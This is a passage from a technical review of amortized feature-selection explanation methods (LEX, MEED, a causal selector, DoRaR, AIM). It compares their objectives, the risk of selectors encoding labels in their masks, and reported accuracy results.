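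LEX needs a good imputation model, which is harder to build for photographs or text than for independent random numbers. All of the LEX experiments explain the classifier inside the LEX model. The framework also allows a fixed black box to replace that classifier. Because filled-in inputs look more natural than zeroed ones, the black box's own predictions could then be used to judge the selections. Senetaire and colleagues describe this option but don't test it.

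### MEED: penalizing informative leftovers

Liang and colleagues address selections that predict the label but miss much of what the black box uses. Their method, MEED, looks for a set $S$ that solves

$$\max_S\ I(X_S;Y)-I(X_{\bar S};Y),$$

where $X_{\bar S}$ is the features left out. A second approximator, the adversary, learns to predict the black box's output from these leftovers. Both approximators minimize their own losses, $L_S$ and $L_{\bar S}$, while the selector minimizes $L_S-L_{\bar S}$. It therefore tries to help the first approximator and hinder the second.

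Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and either word is enough to predict the label. With $k=2$, L2X's objective scores "superb, wonderful" no higher than "superb, the". MEED's objective scores the first pair higher, because the second leaves "wonderful" for the adversary to use. MEED therefore rewards selecting redundant words, which is nearly the opposite of what VIBI was designed to do.

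The adversary should also discourage encoding. If the selected positions form a code, the gaps they leave in the unselected features form the same code, and the adversary can learn it. A code that lowers both losses equally doesn't improve the selector's objective.

But MEED also gives the selector the black box's output as an extra input. Liang and colleagues argue that without this output, a selector may produce masks unrelated to the model. The risk is that a selector that receives the output can copy the answer into its selection without having to classify the review first.

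Their tests with parts of the method removed show this risk is real. The table gives the share of film reviews on which each prediction matched the black box's original label when ten words were selected. The "new network" is again the one Liang and colleagues trained on the masked reviews.

| Version | Selected words: black box | Selected words: new network | Remaining words: black box | Remaining words: new network |
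|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MEED | 98.48% | 98.70% | 59.05% | 81.83% |
| Selector without the output | 92.47% | 91.99% | 54.28% | 79.82% |
| No adversary | 78.31% | 99.33% | 97.62% | 94.42% |
| L2X | 89.23% | 89.05% | 82.90% | 83.81% |

Without the adversary, the new network recovered the label almost perfectly from the selected words, but the black box often didn't predict the same label from those words alone. When those words were removed, the black box still predicted the same label for 97.62% of reviews, so its predictions hardly depended on them. This pattern is a sign that the selector is encoding the label in its choice of words. L2X, whose selector doesn't receive the output, shows no such gap between the two networks.

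The adversary closes the gap, but the full method may still be unfaithful. A selector that receives the output "positive" can pick words that push any sentiment classifier towards "positive", even if the original prediction depended on other words. Both the black box and the new network would then agree with the label. Withholding the output from the selector lowers the score on the selected words by six points, but it also leaves less information in the remaining words. This version still scores about three points higher than L2X, which is a more conservative estimate of the adversary's contribution.

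When the full method kept 25 pixels of a handwritten 3 or 8, the black box gave the same label as for the whole image in 99.04% of cases. The figure was 97.80% for clothing images with 64 pixels kept, and 83% for photographs of gorillas and zebras with a tenth of the pixels kept. On the animal photographs, a new network still recovered the label from the unselected pixels 93% of the time. A tenth of a photograph rarely holds all the evidence for its label, so no selection of that size could have removed all the evidence from the adversary's input.

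Liang and colleagues also tested whether the selections depend on the model at all by randomizing it. The original and new film-review masks had a cosine similarity of 9.39%, so the ten-word masks shared fewer than one word on average. This rules out a selector that ignores the model, but not one that encodes the model's output in its selections.

### The causal selector: what do the selected patches add?

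Tan's 2025 selector maximizes what the selected patches add to the rest of the image. For a fixed set $S$, this quantity is

$$I(X_S;Y\mid X_{\bar S})=I(X;Y)-I(X_{\bar S};Y).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every set, so maximizing the expression means minimizing the information left in the other patches, which is the adversarial half of MEED's objective.

The advantage is clearest for a single feature. If the black box responds only to "wonderful", as in the earlier example, "superb" adds no information about its output once the rest of the review is known.

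This guarantee does not hold for larger sets. In the earlier XOR example, where the black box ignores $X_3$, the correct pair $\{X_1,X_2\}$ adds 0.88 bits to what $X_3$ already reveals about the output. The pair $\{X_1,X_3\}$ adds a full bit, because the remaining feature, $X_2$, reveals nothing on its own. The wrong pair therefore scores higher under the conditional objective, even though it contains an ignored feature, because selecting $X_3$ removes its information from the unselected features. MEED's difference ranks the pairs correctly, with 0.88 bits for the correct pair and 0.12 for the other, provided its two approximators can learn XOR.

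The term "causal" can also mislead here, because the formula measures statistical dependence in the data. If two features always occur together, each scores zero when considered individually, even if the black box uses one of them.

### DoRaR: letting the black box judge a reconstruction

DoRaR ("double-sided remove and reconstruct"), by Qin and colleagues, uses the original black box to test both the selected features and those left out. The selector picks a fixed number of chunks from an image. Random values, drawn for each pixel from the training images, fill the gaps and make the mask harder to recognise. A generative network turns the result into a complete image, which the black box classifies. A second generative network reconstructs an image from the chunks left out, and the black box classifies that too.

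Each side has a loss that adds the black box's prediction error to a weighted reconstruction error. The generative networks minimize their own losses, and the selector minimizes

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{selected}}-\alpha\,L_{\text{left out}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the leftovers. The black box itself does not change, and it receives images that resemble its training data more closely than masked ones do.

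Qin and colleagues tested DoRaR on the ten handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs, using black boxes with 93% and 95% accuracy. The table shows the black box's accuracy on images reconstructed from the selected part and from the rest. With a good selection, accuracy should be high on the first and low on the second.

| Images | Part selected | VIBI: selected / rest | REAL-X: selected / rest | DoRaR: selected / rest |
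|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 of 49 patches | 72.0% / 88.0% | 80.7% / 88.8% | 81.3% / 88.2% |
| Digits | 8 of 49 patches | 84.6% / 85.8% | 85.8% / 85.6% | 86.3% / 84.7% |
| Digits | 24 of 49 patches | 89.6% / 40.1% | 89.0% / 72.8% | 89.1% / 13.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 patches of 4×4 pixels | 26.6% / 48.9% | 32.8% / 49.7% | 36.3% / 49.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 single pixels | 35.2% / 49.5% | 44.3% / 50.8% | 44.4% / 48.4% |

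DoRaR barely improves on REAL-X when judged by the digit patches it selects. Its advantage is that, when the selection is large, it leaves less evidence in the unselected patches. REAL-X's training doesn't reward finding more evidence once the selection contains enough for the prediction. When DoRaR selects 24 patches, the black box's accuracy on the remaining patches is close to chance among the ten digits.

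The results for photographs are less encouraging. In every CIFAR-10 test, the rest of the image gives more accurate predictions than the selection, partly because four patches cover only 6% of the picture. But even the other 94% gives only about 49% accuracy after reconstruction, while the black box classifies 95% of the original images correctly. The filling and reconstruction must destroy much of the useful detail, so the scores depend on the generative network as well as the selection.

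The mouse-movement data provide a stronger test because the altered stretch is known. DoRaR placed 76.51% of its selected points in that stretch, REAL-X 25.43% and VIBI none. SmoothGrad, a gradient-based method, did slightly better than DoRaR at 79.20%, but it needs access to the model's internals and took 29 seconds to explain 100 digit images, compared with 0.17 seconds for DoRaR. REAL-X's use of true labels probably doesn't explain its poor result, since the black box's predictions almost always matched those labels.

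Apart from this hit rate, Qin and colleagues score every method with the kind of reconstruction test that DoRaR trains for, which may favour DoRaR just as EVAL-X might favour REAL-X. The generative network can also add evidence that the selected features don't contain. It learns to make the black box give the right answer, so if any trace of a code survives the random filling, the network could turn that trace into a picture of the right digit. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that random filling cannot hide the mask completely, and they rely on the leftover test to discourage such codes.

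### AIM: choosing $k$ and the label after training

Vo and colleagues designed AIM so that users don't have to fix $k$ or the label in advance. For an input with $d$ features and $C$ possible labels, its explainer network outputs a $d \times C$ matrix $W_x$ with a weight for each feature-label pair. To explain a prediction, AIM ranks the features by their weights in the predicted label's column. The other columns show which features would support other labels.

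AIM learns the weights by querying the black box. A selector proposes random masks $z$, and the black box labels each masked input. The explainer then has to reproduce that label, $\tilde y$, by adding up the weights of the features that are present. With $y$ as the black box's label for the full input and $g$ as an approximator like L2X's, training minimizes

$$\text{CE}\big(\tilde y,\ \text{softmax}(W_x^{\top}z)\big)+\alpha\,\text{CE}\big(y,\ g(z\odot x)\big)+\beta\,\lVert W_x\rVert_{2,1},$$

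averaged over inputs and masks. CE is the cross-entropy loss, and the last term pushes all the weights of an unhelpful feature towards zero together.

In an invented example, a mask keeps the words "acting", "superb" and "thin". Their weights for "positive" are 0.8, 2.0 and −0.5, totaling 2.3, and their weights for "negative" total 0.4. The softmax turns these totals into a probability of 0.87 for "positive". The loss is small if the black box also labels the three words "positive", but if it labels them "negative", training changes the weights.

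The first term ties the explanation to the black box's behaviour more directly than L2X or VIBI does, since two models that make the same predictions on every full review may make different ones on partial reviews. The term also relies on the black box's predictions for texts with most words blanked out, the unnatural inputs that REAL-X and LEX try to avoid. The weights are additive within each review, so "bad" must contribute the same amount whether or not the mask keeps "not".

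The second term is L2X's objective with a different sampler, and it still trains a selector and an approximator jointly. The selector could therefore encode the prediction in its choice of features. This would harm the explanation less directly than in L2X, because AIM takes its explanation from the weight matrix rather than the selector's mask.

REAL-X and INVASE avoid a fixed $k$ by penalizing each selected feature, but the penalty weight is harder to interpret than $k$. Senetaire and colleagues found that the same weight led to very different numbers of selected pixels depending on how they filled in the unselected ones. They used a fixed selection rate for their main comparisons because a user can more easily guess how much of an image should matter than how large the penalty should be.
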